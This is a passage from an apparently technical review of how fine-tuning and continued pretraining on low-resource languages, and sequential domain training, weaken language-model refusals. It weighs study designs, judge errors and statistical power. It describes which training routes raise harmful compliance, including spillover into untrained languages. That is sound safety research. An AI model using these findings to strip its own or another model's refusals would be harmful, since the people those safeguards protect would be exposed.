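| Standard error of one model's rate | 4.6 | 2.2 |
| Standard error of the difference | 6.5 | 3.1 |
| Smallest significant difference | 12.7 | 6.1 |
| True difference that the test would detect 80% of the time | 18.1 | 8.7 |
| Smallest significant difference if both models get the same prompts and disagree on 20% of them | 8.8 | 4.2 |

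If a rare-data model and its control each get a different set of 100 prompts, the test will usually miss a ten-point increase in compliance. Giving both models the same prompts takes no extra work and makes the test more sensitive, because only the prompts on which they disagree count. McNemar's test, which Nikkumbh and colleagues used for each language and seed, makes this comparison. If two models disagree on 20 of 100 prompts, a split of 15 to 5 is significant, but 14 to 6 is not. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) is a general guide to these calculations for language models.

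More prompts measure one trained model more precisely, but the question is what the training data do, and another run on the same data would produce a different model. If σ is the standard deviation between runs and each dataset gets k runs, then for separate prompt sets

standard error of R − C ≈ √(2σ²/k + 2p(1 − p)/n)

Increasing n shrinks only the second term. Kirouane and Petrocheilos show how large the first term can be. They trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason in Greek three times, changing only the seed, and it scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on a test of 1,000 Greek questions, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. If σ is that large and each dataset gets one run, a difference would have to exceed about 12 points to be significant, even with unlimited prompts. Five runs per dataset would lower the threshold to about 5.5 points.

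They found this out only after building several new training sets to improve the score. All the differences they had been interpreting were smaller than the 7.7-point range between seeds. They calculated that detecting a 6.3-point difference with 90% probability would take about 11 runs per version, and detecting a 3.2-point difference would take about 40.

Those numbers do not carry over directly to refusals. The Greek test measured correct answers, and its three runs give only a rough estimate of σ, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7 points. Safety scores can vary much more, since changing only the seed shifted one of Cao and colleagues' results by more than 20 points. They can also vary less, as in Nikkumbh and colleagues' main experiment, where three seeds gave flagged rates in Korean of 15.5%, 18.9% and 19.2%. A team has to measure σ for its own model, and a published error range may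 not include the spread between seeds. Nikkumbh and colleagues state that their intervals cover the choice of prompts but not this spread.

### Judges that read the language badly

Most teams score answers with an automatic judge, and its mistakes affect the comparison in a predictable way if they are the same for every model. Let s be the share of harmful answers that the judge flags and f the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake. If the true harmful rate is p, the measured rate is s·p + f·(1 − p), and so

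measured difference = (s − f) × true difference

If a judge catches 80% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones, a true difference of ten points between the models will be measured as seven. Error rates that are the same for both models therefore make the effect of rarity look smaller. But if the judge wrongly flags 5% of the control's harmless answers and 10% of the rare-data model's, a difference of up to five points can appear where none exists.

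Nikkumbh and colleagues found signs of this second problem. Their judge, Qwen3Guard, flagged 5.6% of the model's Korean answers to harmless requests before fine-tuning and 11.1% after fine-tuning on all three languages. If the judge flagged more answers only because their style had changed, correcting for this would reduce the rise on harmful requests from 12.7 points to 7.2. The correction is rough because the harmless requests were written to look dangerous and nobody read the answers.

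They also had people read the Korean answers without knowing which model had written them. For one seed, the judge measured a rise of 14.1 points. Three native speakers from outside the team read answers to the same requests, or a sample of them, and found rises of 6.0, 9.6 and 10.4 points, roughly 40% to 75% of the judge's figure. One team member read smaller samples and detected no significant rise. On a second model, IBM's Granite 4.1, two of four readers detected a rise. The Korean damage in Tiny Aya appears real, but the judge's figure was too high.

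The judge, Qwen3Guard, probably missed harmful answers in Swahili. When it scored the Swahili text directly, it found almost no change after fine-tuning (+0.3 points from 6.2%). The team then translated the answers it had judged safe into English and had it score them again. This raised the flagged rate to 17.9% for the original model and 25% to 29% for the fine-tuned ones. These rates are not reliable, because a second scoring can only add flags and nobody checked the translations. Still, the first result is only weak evidence that fine-tuning left safety in Swahili unaffected.

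Other studies also find that judge models do worse in some languages. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) reports that three judge models usually matched human labels of compliance and refusal more than 85% of the time, but were less accurate and varied more in Igbo. For *IndicSafe* (2026), a test for South Asian languages, 18 bilingual annotators labeled 3,000 answers. GPT-4o's agreement with them averaged a Cohen's kappa of 0.63 across languages.

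Kappa is more informative here than the percentage of matching labels. If 95% of answers are safe, a judge that calls everything safe agrees with people 95% of the time but detects no unsafe answers, and its kappa is zero. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) warns that agreement between judges can look high for this reason. Using several judges doesn't guarantee reliable labels either, since they may disagree with one another. A survey of 33 papers, *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), found that most relied on a single judge and that researchers tended to trust its verdicts too much. Native speakers should read a sample of answers from both fine-tuned models, because checking only the original model would miss any change in style caused by fine-tuning.

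### Missed refusals, nonsense and general caution

A search for refusal phrases can miss many safe answers. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026), a phrase search and a safety classifier disagreed on 9,653 of 91,090 answers to harmful requests. In 92% of these disagreements, the classifier rated the answer safe even though it contained no refusal phrase. Counting those answers as compliance would add almost ten percentage points to the harmful rate. A list of English phrases would miss even more safe answers from a model that has learned to refuse in Hausa.

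Incoherent answers can lower the harm score by hiding harm, which is the floor effect, or raise it if a judge mistakes incoherence for harm. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on multiple-choice science questions with one-letter answers, and some versions then answered harmful requests with single letters too. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, labeled many of those letters unsafe. The version with the best science score had a harmful rate of 48.7%, against 27.0% for the original model, and at least part of that increase probably reflects lost fluency. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) instructs its judge to count a garbled answer, or one in the wrong language, as a non-refusal unless it clearly declines, so a model that becomes incoherent can appear to refuse less often.

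Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always measuring perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns a text low probability. They measured it with GPT-2, which was trained mainly on English, so a test in Amharic or Irish would need a model trained on that language, or a human reader.

A fall in refusals may also be part of a general fall in caution. Heimann and Jacob (2026), in *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on school arithmetic with five seeds and tested it on both harmful and harmless requests. Refusals fell from 95.5% to 81.0% on harmful requests and from 19.8% to 7.3% on harmless ones. The gap between the two rates, which they call J, fell only from 75.7 to 73.7 points, so the model still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones nearly as well, even though it helped with more of the harmful ones.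 If a rare-data model refuses less than its control, testing both on harmless requests in the same language can show whether it has become worse at telling the two kinds of request apart or refuses less of everything.

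## What happens to refusals after fine-tuning on a new language

In *Tongue-Tied*, Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025) tried to teach a Llama 3 chat model Newari, a language spoken by a small population in Nepal, which the model could not write at all. They used Google Translate to put Alpaca's 52,000 instructions and answers into Newari, then trained the model on the translations for three passes with LoRA. They then gave it 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set, in English and in Newari. GPT-4o labeled each answer safe, unsafe or neutral, after translation into English where necessary.

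The model gave unsafe answers to 32 of the English requests and 44 of the Newari ones. Another version, also trained on translation exercises between English and Newari, which used a tenth of the data, gave unsafe answers to 44 requests in English and 49 in Newari. A judge model rated this version's unsafe English answers as more harmful, at 5.98 on average compared with 3.62, but scored the Newari answers about the same for both versions. Upadhayay and Behzadan suggest that training on Newari alone suppresses English, and that the translation exercises let the model draw on its English knowledge again.

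These rates are high, but we can't tell how much Newari contributed to them, because the experiment has no English control and the paper gives no score for the model before fine-tuning. Training on the original English Alpaca also weakens refusals. It raised harmful compliance by a median of 22 points in Cao and colleagues' LoRA runs, and the Llama 2 models that Qi and colleagues trained on it for one pass ended with rates between 16% and 46%, depending on the settings. An English-trained copy of this Llama 3 model might well have reached 32%.

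Upadhayay and Behzadan also trained models on two invented languages. Those models gave unsafe answers to 28 and 32 of the English requests, about as many as the Newari model did. If training on three very different languages weakens English refusals about equally, the cause is more likely to be something the training runs shared, such as the Alpaca content or the training settings.

The figure of 44 for Newari requests is harder to interpret. Before training, the model could not write Newari, so it could hardly have given a harmful answer in it. At least part of any increase in harmful answers therefore comes from the model learning the language.

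Chance may also have contributed, because the team trained only one model on each dataset. When Cao and colleagues repeated a run with three different seeds, harmful compliance varied by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. Upadhayay and Behzadan report that the translation exercises significantly increased unsafe answers in English, from 32 to 44 out of 100. If the two sets of answers are treated as separate samples, the p-value is about 0.08, though a test that pairs the answers by request could give a lower one.

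The review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* infers from this experiment that adapting models to African languages may make them less safe. That is a reasonable warning about fine-tuning in general, but the experiment doesn't show whether the language itself contributes.

### The same examples in nine languages

Hawkins and colleagues fine-tuned six small chat models on eight languages (Chinese, Danish, Greek, Hindi, Irish, Portuguese, Spanish and Tagalog), with English as a control. The models were Gemma 3 (1 and 4 billion parameters), Llama 3.2 (1 and 3 billion) and Qwen3 (0.6 and 4 billion). For the English control, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 1,000 examples modeled on the Dolly dataset, and the team read them to check that none touched on a harmful subject.

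The team fine-tuned each of six models on each of nine languages, with three seeds and either one or three passes through the data, which produced 324 models. The six originals and 27 models trained with a gentler setting bring the total to 357. The team tested every model on the harmful requests of SORRY-Bench in English, and also tested models trained on another language in that language (local evaluation). The results below are for one pass unless stated otherwise.

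The same thousand examples affected the models differently. Gemma 3 1B's refusals weakened the most. After training on any language except Irish, its rate of harmful compliance often doubled in both English and the local language. Both Llama 3.2 models complied with more harmful requests in English, whatever the training language. In the local language, the 1B model's compliance rose in some cases and fell in others, while the 3B model's rose only after training on Hindi, Portuguese, Spanish or English.

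Testing Gemma 3 4B only in English would have missed the damage. Training on English barely changed how often the model complied with harmful requests in English, and training on other languages generally lowered that rate. In the local tests, however, compliance rose sharply. After training on Portuguese, the model complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before.

Qwen3 0.6B complied with 83.2% of the harmful English requests before any training, so training could not remove many refusals. Its compliance fell after training on every language except Chinese. Training on Hindi lowered compliance from 83.2% to 36.5% in English and from 42.3% to 4.8% in Hindi. This was probably not an improvement in safety, because the model also complied with fewer harmless requests, and Hawkins and colleagues suspect that it was breaking down. Longer training may also cause the other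 models to break down. In limited tests with five passes over the training data, compliance often fell to zero.

The team concludes that languages other than English tend to amplify the effect of fine-tuning. In two thirds of cases, training on another language increased compliance in that language by a larger factor than training on English increased compliance in English. But factors are a poor basis for this comparison, because the models usually start from lower compliance outside English, which makes a modest rise a large multiple. After training on Hindi, Gemma 3 1B's compliance in Hindi rose from 16.6% to 42.0%, a factor of 2.5. After training on English, its compliance in English rose from 30.2% to 65.5%, a factor of 2.2. In percentage points, the rise was smaller in Hindi (25) than in English (35).

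A low starting rate can also reflect poor comprehension, and Hawkins and colleagues suggest that some local rises may come from better command of the language. Their perplexity measurements give little support to this explanation for Portuguese. Perplexity on Wikipedia text in each training language shifted consistently only for Irish, so 1,000 examples probably did not make the models much more fluent in the other languages.

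### Lost refusals and general ability

To check whether general damage from fine-tuning could explain lost refusals, Hawkins and colleagues tested the models on TinyMMLU, a shortened English exam of general knowledge. They found no consistent link between exam scores and harmful compliance. Among the versions of Gemma 3 1B, higher scores went with higher compliance. Llama 3.2 1B became more compliant as its scores fell. In Gemma 3 4B and the two Qwen models, compliance mostly fell while scores held steady or improved. They therefore describe safety as decoupled from capability. A developer can't infer from an adapted model's good exam scores that it still refuses harmful requests.

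Compliance with harmless requests hardly changed in Gemma 3 1B, even though compliance with harmful requests rose steeply. In Llama 3.2 3B, compliance with harmless requests fell while compliance with harmful ones rose. Both clearly fell only in Qwen3 0.6B.

Nikkumbh and colleagues tested the general-damage idea more directly on Tiny Aya by replacing the weight changes from harmless fine-tuning with random changes of the same size. After the real fine-tuning, the share of Korean answers that their classifier flagged as unsafe rose by 14.1 points. The random changes moved it by only 0.3 points, up in one trial and down in the other, so the size of the change cannot explain the rise. The random changes also left the model's ordinary answers as good as before, so the test does not rule out that refusals and quality decline for a shared reason.

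In another experiment, the same model was fine-tuned to summarize news articles in one sentence. This made it better at summarizing but worse at refusing in Korean, where the flagged rate rose by 4.5 points. Its score for answering general instructions also fell by 0.45 on a seven-point scale.

### Subtracting the English control

Hawkins and colleagues fine-tuned models at two training strengths, which makes it possible to isolate the effect of language at each. LoRA multiplies the product of its added matrices by a factor, α/r, before adding it to the original weights. The main runs used a factor of 8, which the team equates to a learning rate of about 4 × 10⁻⁴. The gentler runs used a factor of 2, or about 1 × 10⁻⁴ by the same conversion.

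In the earlier notation, the total change splits into the effect of fine-tuning on the English examples and what the change of language adds:

R − U = (C − U) + (R − C)

The table applies this to Hindi, with all requests in English. The first three columns of figures are compliance rates in percent, and the last two are differences in percentage points.

| Model and training strength | Untouched (U) | English data (C) | Hindi data (R) | Fine-tuning (C − U) | Added by Hindi (R − C) |
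|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, strong | 30.2 | 65.5 | 76.8 | +35.3 | +11.3 |
| Gemma 3 1B, gentle | 30.2 | 44.1 | 44.8 | +13.9 | +0.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, strong | 34.5 | 38.4 | 50.5 | +3.9 | +12.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, gentle | 34.5 | 35.0 | 43.0 | +0.5 | +8.0 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, strong | 83.2 | 69.8 | 36.5 | −13.4 | −33.3 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, gentle | 83.2 | 66.8 | 46.0 | −16.4 | −20.8 |

Under strong training, switching from English to Hindi data added about the same amount to the rise in Gemma and Llama. That amount was a quarter of the total rise in Gemma, where the rest also occurred with English data, and three quarters of the total in Llama.

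The effect of language also depends on training strength. Under gentle training, it almost disappeared in Gemma, but most of it remained in Llama. The effect can also be unstable. In Gemma, Portuguese data added 6.5 points under strong training, but under gentle training the result was 7.3 points below the English control. In Llama, Portuguese data added 11.1 points under strong training and 7.1 under gentle training.

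With 440 requests, a difference of seven or more points is too large to attribute to the choice of requests alone. Variation between training runs is a bigger concern, because each rate is an average over three seeds and the published table does not give the spread between them. The Qwen rows are the least informative, since the model's falling compliance probably reflects a loss of coherence.

Even the larger differences may not hold in bigger models. In a smaller experiment with gentle training, Hawkins and colleagues compared English and Hindi data on Llama-3.1-8B. The model's compliance with English requests rose more after training on English than after training on Hindi, the reverse of the result in Llama 3.2 1B.

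None of this is evidence about rare languages yet. Hindi and Portuguese are both at level 4 on the scale from 0 to 5, so the last column measures the effect of switching from English to another well-resourced language. That effect could come from the script, the quality of the translation or the distance from English. If rarity had an effect, the increase would be larger in languages with less text.

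### Whether rarer languages do more damage

Hawkins and colleagues tested this across all nine languages. For each model, they calculated the rank correlation between a language's resource level and the factor by which harmful compliance grew after fine-tuning. A negative correlation would mean that lower-resource languages tended to produce larger increases.

In the local tests, the correlation was positive for all six models. It was statistically significant for Gemma 3 1B (0.70, p = 0.035) and Llama 3.2 1B (0.84, p = 0.005), so in these two models the better-resourced languages showed larger rises. The other four correlations were between 0.23 and 0.62 and were not significant. With English requests, none of the six correlations was significant, and only one was negative (−0.11).

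That is some evidence against the rarity hypothesis, though weaker than it looks. With only nine languages, a correlation has to reach about 0.67 to be significant, so the test could easily miss a moderate effect in either direction. The team also calculated twelve correlations, and even the strongest narrowly misses the p-value below 0.0042 that a standard correction for that number would require.

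The choice of languages is another limitation. English, Chinese and Spanish are at level 5, Portuguese and Hindi at level 4, Danish, Greek and Tagalog at level 3, and Irish at level 2. None is comparable to Newari. Irish is the closest this experiment comes to a low-resource language with an English control, but 17% of the Irish translations were inaccurate, and Hawkins and colleagues think this may explain the low compliance of the Irish-trained models. Translation was also weak in Tagalog, so the measurements were poorest for the lower-resource languages.

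A simpler explanation for the positive correlations in the two small models may be that these models write some languages better than others. A model with one billion parameters already writes passable Spanish, so once its refusals weaken, it can give usable harmful help in Spanish. It may not be able to do so in Irish, however weak its refusals are. This would fit the correlations being significant only in small models and only in local tests. If this explanation is right, fine-tuning on a rare language still weakens refusals, but the model writes the language too poorly to give usable harmful help.

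*Language Models are Homer Simpson!* by Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024) includes an older comparison on a larger model, Llama-2-7B-Chat. They trained it on Alpaca in English, or on a Chinese or Hindi version mixed with an equal amount of English, about 50,000 examples of each. They tested it on CatQA, their own set of 550 harmful questions in English, Chinese and Vietnamese, and GPT-4 judged the answers. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers after LoRA and after full fine-tuning.

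| Language of the questions | Untouched | English data (LoRA / full) | Chinese and English data (LoRA / full) | Hindi and English data (LoRA / full) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.2 | 33.2 / 34.0 | 36.0 / 28.9 | 21.2 / 8.0 |
| Chinese | 15.3 | 54.6 / 54.5 | 55.7 / 49.4 | not tested |
| Vietnamese | 10.2 | 53.8 / 51.1 | 53.4 / 39.8 | not tested |

On English questions, the model trained partly on Hindi was less harmful than the one trained only on English, by 12 points with LoRA and 26 with full fine-tuning. It also did better on three other English test sets. Chinese data made the model more harmful than English data did in half of the comparisons and less harmful in the other half. These results show no sign that Hindi or Chinese damaged this model more than English did, whereas Hindi clearly did more damage than English to Llama 3.2 1B.

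The mixed datasets were about twice as large as the English one, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of language. The Hindi examples also came from a separately published "cleaned" version of Alpaca, so their content may differ from that of the English and Chinese examples. The results still show that the direction of the language effect can change with the model and the dataset, and that a developer can't predict it from the language's resource level.

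### Damage in languages outside the training data

The same table shows how models trained only on English respond to requests in Chinese. Hawkins and colleagues did not give their English-trained models requests in other languages in their main local tests. Training on English alone raised the share of unsafe answers in Chinese from 15% to 55%. Adding Chinese data raised that share by one more point with LoRA and lowered it by five points with full fine-tuning, so the Chinese examples caused little or none of the increase.

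After LoRA training on English, the share of unsafe answers rose by almost 44 percentage points for Vietnamese questions and by 31 points for English ones, even though Vietnamese was in neither dataset. Fine-tuning can therefore weaken refusals more in another language than in the training language, even if the developer never intended to change how the model handles that other language.

Nikkumbh and colleagues observed the same spread in a newer model with much less data. When they trained Tiny Aya on 600 Chinese examples, the flagged rate in Korean rose by 11.6 points, about as much as after training on Korean itself. In their main runs, on English, Korean and Chinese together, the largest increases included several languages that the model had not been trained on:

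| Test language | In the training data? | Rise in flagged answers (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Korean | yes | 12.7 |
| Thai | no | 11.7 |
| Javanese | no | 9.4 |
| Vietnamese | no | 8.1 |
| Chinese | yes | 4.4 |
| English | yes | 0.9 (not significant) |

Javanese, the only low-resource language in this table, is in the middle. The order does not follow the amount of text available in each language. However, the classifier overstated the rise in Korean, and nobody checked its accuracy in Thai, Javanese or Vietnamese.

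Swahili was also absent from the training data. Tiny Aya refused 50.9% of the harmful Swahili requests before training and 9.3 percentage points fewer afterwards. The classifier flagged almost no additional answers as unsafe, but it was unreliable in Swahili. The drop also depended on the training data. Nikkumbh and colleagues detected no drop in Swahili after training on a different set of 519 harmless examples, written or edited by people.

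The fourfold rise in Gemma 3 4B is therefore a risk to Portuguese speakers, but English examples might have had the same effect, so the rise isn't evidence that the use of Portuguese caused it.

### How far the models moved internally

Hawkins and colleagues also looked inside their models for a reason why the same examples had such different effects. They gave each model 44 harmful and 44 harmless prompts in English and recorded its activations, the numbers that each layer passes on to the next, at the last token of each prompt. For a given layer, they defined a direction that separates the two kinds of prompt:

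v = average activation for harmful prompts − average activation for harmless prompts

The drift is v after fine-tuning minus v before, measured in a layer about four fifths of the way through each model. The drift vectors were reduced to two dimensions for comparison, which kept between 65% and 78% of the variation. The amount of drift is the distance from the origin in those two dimensions.

Training on English moved the direction most in five of the six models, yet the English-trained versions often stayed closest to the original rate of harmful compliance. The amount of internal change therefore doesn't measure how much safety a model has lost.

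The relation between drift and behavior also differed between model families. In the two Llama models, compliance rose most in the versions that drifted least, and versions that drifted more were closer to their original behavior. In Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 4B, versions that drifted little tended to refuse more than before, and those that drifted more were again closer to the original. The two smallest models, Gemma 3 1B and Qwen3 0.6B, showed no consistent pattern. Hawkins and colleagues propose that a small shift leaves a model in an uncertain state, which makes some architectures comply more and others refuse more.

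This is a hypothesis about what causes the pattern. Each model contributes only nine points, one per training language, and the English-trained version is usually an outlier, which can produce much of a correlation by itself. The team also did not alter the direction to test whether behavior would change. Because the prompts and compliance scores were both in English, the analysis cannot explain the local-language results, including the rise in Portuguese.

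### Adapting models to African languages

For many African languages, refusals are hard to interpret even before fine-tuning. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a case study of Hausa, began with a model that refused all 500 harmful Hausa prompts. A judge model rated 96.2% of those refusals as low quality and only 0.4% as high quality. The model was also unhelpful on 74.4% of harmless prompts. Its responses often did not address the Hausa text, so if training on harmless Hausa conversations lowered its refusal rate, the drop could simply mean that it now understood some of the requests.

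*BYOL* (2026) shows how much such an adaptation can change a model's comprehension. The project adapted Gemma 3 to Chichewa, a language of southern Africa, and to Māori by continuing pretraining, instruction tuning, and then merging the adapted model with other weights. On a Chichewa reading test with four answer options, the original 4-billion-parameter chat model answered 29% of the questions correctly, compared with 25% expected from guessing. The adapted model answered 55% correctly. The comparisons in Chichewa and Māori cover knowledge, reasoning, reading and translation, but not refusals.

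An English control only partly solves this problem, because a copy trained on English examples would still understand little Chichewa. On Chichewa requests, the difference R − C would therefore include the effect of learning the language as well as any loss of refusals. Measuring R − C on English requests avoids this, because both copies can read them, but it does not measure safety for Chichewa speakers. For them, the share of relevant Chichewa answers that are harmful is more informative, though it cannot show whether missing refusals were lost or never existed.

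## How losses build up over continued pretraining and successive domains

A few thousand translated instructions are usually too few to teach a model a language it handles poorly, so developers often continue pretraining on hundreds of millions of tokens. An organization may also adapt the same model to several domains in turn, such as medicine and then law. Both involve many more weight updates than a short fine-tuning run, so small losses of safety per update could add up to a large one.

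### Why small updates add up

*Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats the loss of refusals after training on harmless data as a case of catastrophic forgetting. In its experiments, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B gave more harmful answers after training on arithmetic problems, sentiment labels or code.

A standard approximation shows how this can happen. Let L be the safety loss, which is low when the model gives refusals of harmful requests a high probability. If training changes the weights from θ to θ + Δ, then for small changes

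L(θ + Δ) ≈ L(θ) + gᵀΔ + ½ ΔᵀHΔ

Here g is the gradient, the slope of the safety loss along each weight, and H is the curvature, the matrix of second derivatives that measures how quickly that slope changes. Safety training pushes g toward zero, so at first gᵀΔ contributes little and most of the damage comes from the curvature term.

Suppose all the updates move the model along one line, where the safety loss has a curvature of 2 and a starting slope of zero. Moving a distance x then raises the loss by x². One update of length 0.01 raises it by 0.0001, which no test would detect. A hundred such updates in the same direction raise it by 1, ten thousand times as much, and would reduce the probability of a refusal from 95% to about 35%. A hundred updates that go randomly back and forth would raise the loss by only 0.01 on average, leaving the probability at 94%.

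A second hundred updates in the same direction do more damage than the first, because the slope of the loss is no longer zero. If the loss is the square of the distance from the starting point, moving from 1 to 2 raises it by 3, and moving from 2 to 3 raises it by 5. A model that has already lost some safety may therefore lose more from the next dataset, even if that dataset is no worse than the first.

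In Nikkumbh and colleagues' experiment, random weight changes barely affected refusals, while changes of the same size from harmless fine-tuning weakened them. This suggests that in a real model, the curvature is high in some directions and close to zero in most.

The approximation also fails for large changes. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work on a "safety basin", a region around the original weights in which random changes leave refusals intact. Safety collapses abruptly at the edge of this region. If fine-tuning moves a model toward that edge, the model could pass a safety test after one round of training and fail after an equally mild second round.

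### Whether surprising text does more damage

Text to which the model assigns low probability produces larger gradients. If rare text made every update twice as long, the curvature term would be four times as large after the same number of steps. But AdamW, a common optimizer, divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients, which removes much of the difference. The direction of the updates may then matter more than their size. Text in a single new language could push the model in the same direction at nearly every step, toward predicting that language's words, while a mixed dataset would push it in several directions.

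Bach and colleagues tested the link between gradients and safety in English by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on different sets of 3,000 examples from Dolly. Before fine-tuning, the model gave unsafe answers to 2.1% of AdvBench requests. The rate rose to 18.4% with the examples that had the largest gradients, 12.7% with a random selection and 5.8% with examples near the median. The three sets ranked in the same order for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

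The examples with the largest gradients had an average loss of 5.23 per token, compared with 2.33 for those near the median. The difference came from their format. Their answers averaged 11.5 tokens, and many of the examples were classification exercises or questions with short factual answers, where the model would normally have written much more. The result therefore does not show that unusual subjects or rare languages are dangerous. It may also overstate the damage, since the team used Llama Guard as the judge. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that Llama Guard labels many one-letter answers unsafe, and a model trained on short answers may produce more of them.

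### Starting from a base model or a chat model

A base model has no safety training to lose. A developer who continues its pretraining in Amharic can add instruction tuning and safety training afterwards, or can borrow both from an existing chat model by simple arithmetic on the weights:

new chat model = adapted base model + (original chat model − original base model)

The difference in brackets is called a chat vector. This method requires both the base and chat versions of the original model, and companies do not always release the base version. Microsoft withheld it for Phi-3 and Phi-4 for safety reasons, so anyone adapting those models has to start from the chat version and risk weakening its refusals.

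In *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data*, Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2024) compared the two routes, the chat vector and direct training of the chat model, on Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B in seven languages, including Amharic, Burmese and Sinhala. They measured truthfulness in the new language and whether the model gave benign sentences a higher probability than hateful ones. Both routes generally improved these scores, except that Llama 3.1's truthfulness fell by 11 points with the chat vector and 14 points with direct training. Neither test measures refusals, and the improvements may simply reflect better comprehension.

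The text a base model is trained on before safety training can still affect how well the safety training lasts. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) continued the pretraining of a base model on 500 million tokens of either web text or safety-related text, then gave both versions the same instruction tuning, followed by training on pairs of better and worse answers. The training on answer pairs weakened refusals in both versions, but less in the one trained on safety text. In one comparison, that version's final refusal rate was 69.1%, compared with 59.0% for the version trained on web text. Someone who adapts a base model can't assume that the usual safety training will work equally well afterwards.

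### Early forgetting during continued pretraining

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*, Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025) studied the effect of leaving English out of the training text. They trained the base Llama 2 7B model on about 4.7 billion tokens, either entirely in Basque or with 20% English. The two versions became about equally good at predicting Basque text.

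The difference appeared in the model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, called in-context learning. The team tested this with 1,050 small puzzles, such as choosing the largest of three numbers after seeing a few solved cases. The original model solved 44.7% of them. When the training data included no English, its score dropped almost to zero within the first few steps and recovered to only 20.1% by the end. With English included, it finished at 43.4%. Including English in only the first tenth of the training steps still gave a final score of 42.9%.

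These results concern only capability, because the models had no safety training and the team did not test them on harmful requests. The weight measurements are still relevant to the theory of forgetting. The weights had moved seven times as far from their starting point without English as with it after 100 steps, and fifteen times as far after 1,000 steps. If a chat model's weights moved seven times as far along a direction that affects refusals, the curvature term would be 49 times as large. The experiment does not show whether training on Basque moves the weights in such a direction.

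The size of the effect also depends on the model. Llama 3.1 8B, which already predicted Basque far better, lost almost none of its in-context learning ability when the team left English out of the training data.

Overall scores can hide losses of this kind. Khan, Khoury and Kosseim (2026), in *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, trained nine models on 30 million tokens of Québec French. After training on formal text, one small model's score rose from 27.5 to 35.7 on regional expressions but fell from 56.2 to 37.7 on reading comprehension. They did not measure safety, but overall scores could hide a drop in refusals in the same way.

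### Safety scores after continued pretraining

Li and Lee (2024) made an early direct measurement on a chat model in *Examining Forgetting in Continual Pre-training of Aligned Large Language Models*. They trained Llama-2-7b-chat on a billion tokens of Traditional Chinese and tested it with prompts designed to elicit toxic statements about social groups. The share of toxic answers rose from 0.22% to 5.74% for Chinese prompts but only from 0.03% to 0.05% for English ones. The model's score on a separate English truthfulness test fell from 44.6 to 40.2.

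The rise in Chinese is not clear evidence of forgetting, because the original model nearly always answered Chinese prompts in English. Training changed that, and across several training methods, the versions that wrote more Chinese also produced more toxic text. (The first column of figures comes from a different set of Chinese prompts.)

| Version of Llama-2-7b-chat | Answers written in Chinese | Toxic answers to Chinese prompts |
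|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.95% | 0.22% |
| LoRA, low learning rate | 28.85% | 0.79% |
| Full training with the feed-forward layers frozen | 63.80% | 3.31% |
| Full training | 83.50% | 5.74% |
| LoRA, learning rate ten times higher | 90.85% | 7.97% |

Much of the increase may therefore come from the model switching to a language in which its safety training had always been weaker. Some of that training evidently survived, since the base version of Llama 2 also usually answered in Chinese but gave toxic answers 24.80% of the time.

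Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2025) studied low-resource languages in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Target Language Adaptation of LLMs via Source-Shielded Updates*. They continued the pretraining of two Olmo 2 chat models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, on 200 million tokens of one language at a time, then tested the models in English on a suite of safety benchmarks. With ordinary full training, the average safety score fell from 85.1 to 79.7 in the smaller model and from 82.1 to 73.7 in the larger one. The table gives the safety losses in points for each language, along with the smaller model's loss on an English instruction-following test.

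| Language | Share of Common Crawl | Safety loss, 7B | Safety loss, 13B | Instruction-following loss, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nepali | 0.0521% | 8.1 | 7.6 | 15.5 |
| Kyrgyz | 0.0103% | 6.0 | 11.1 | 19.5 |
| Amharic | 0.0032% | 5.1 | 2.9 | 18.0 |
| Hausa | 0.0032% | 4.4 | 16.4 | 25.8 |
| Igbo | 0.0007% | 3.5 | 3.9 | 30.6 |

In the 7B model, the rarer languages damaged safety less, the opposite of what the rarity hypothesis predicts. The pattern disappears in the 13B model, where Hausa did the most damage and Amharic the least. Yamaguchi and colleagues also warn against comparing languages directly, because the data differ.

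The last column suggests another reason for caution. Training on Igbo reduced the 7B model's safety score the least but its ability to follow instructions the most, so the small safety loss could partly be a floor effect.

The safety loss grew more slowly than the amount of training text. Training the 7B model on 20 million tokens of Igbo lowered its safety score by 1.6 points, and ten times as much text lowered it by 3.5. Over the same increase, the loss in instruction following grew from 3.0 points to 30.6. If these single runs are representative, nearly half of the safety loss occurs in the first tenth of the text, so a developer can't avoid that loss just by using a small corpus. In the newer Olmo 3 7B, 200 million tokens of Igbo lowered the safety score by only 0.8 points.

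The experiment had no English control. The team removed the markers that separate a user's message from the model's answer, as is usual when training on plain text. English web pages in the same format might have weakened refusals just as much.

### Medicine, law and code in turn

*SafeAnchor* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat with LoRA on medical exam questions, then on legal reasoning tasks and then on programming exercises, and later added finance and science. Each stage used 5,000 English examples and made three passes through the data. The table shows average safety scores over five seeds for ordinary training and for the paper's protective method.

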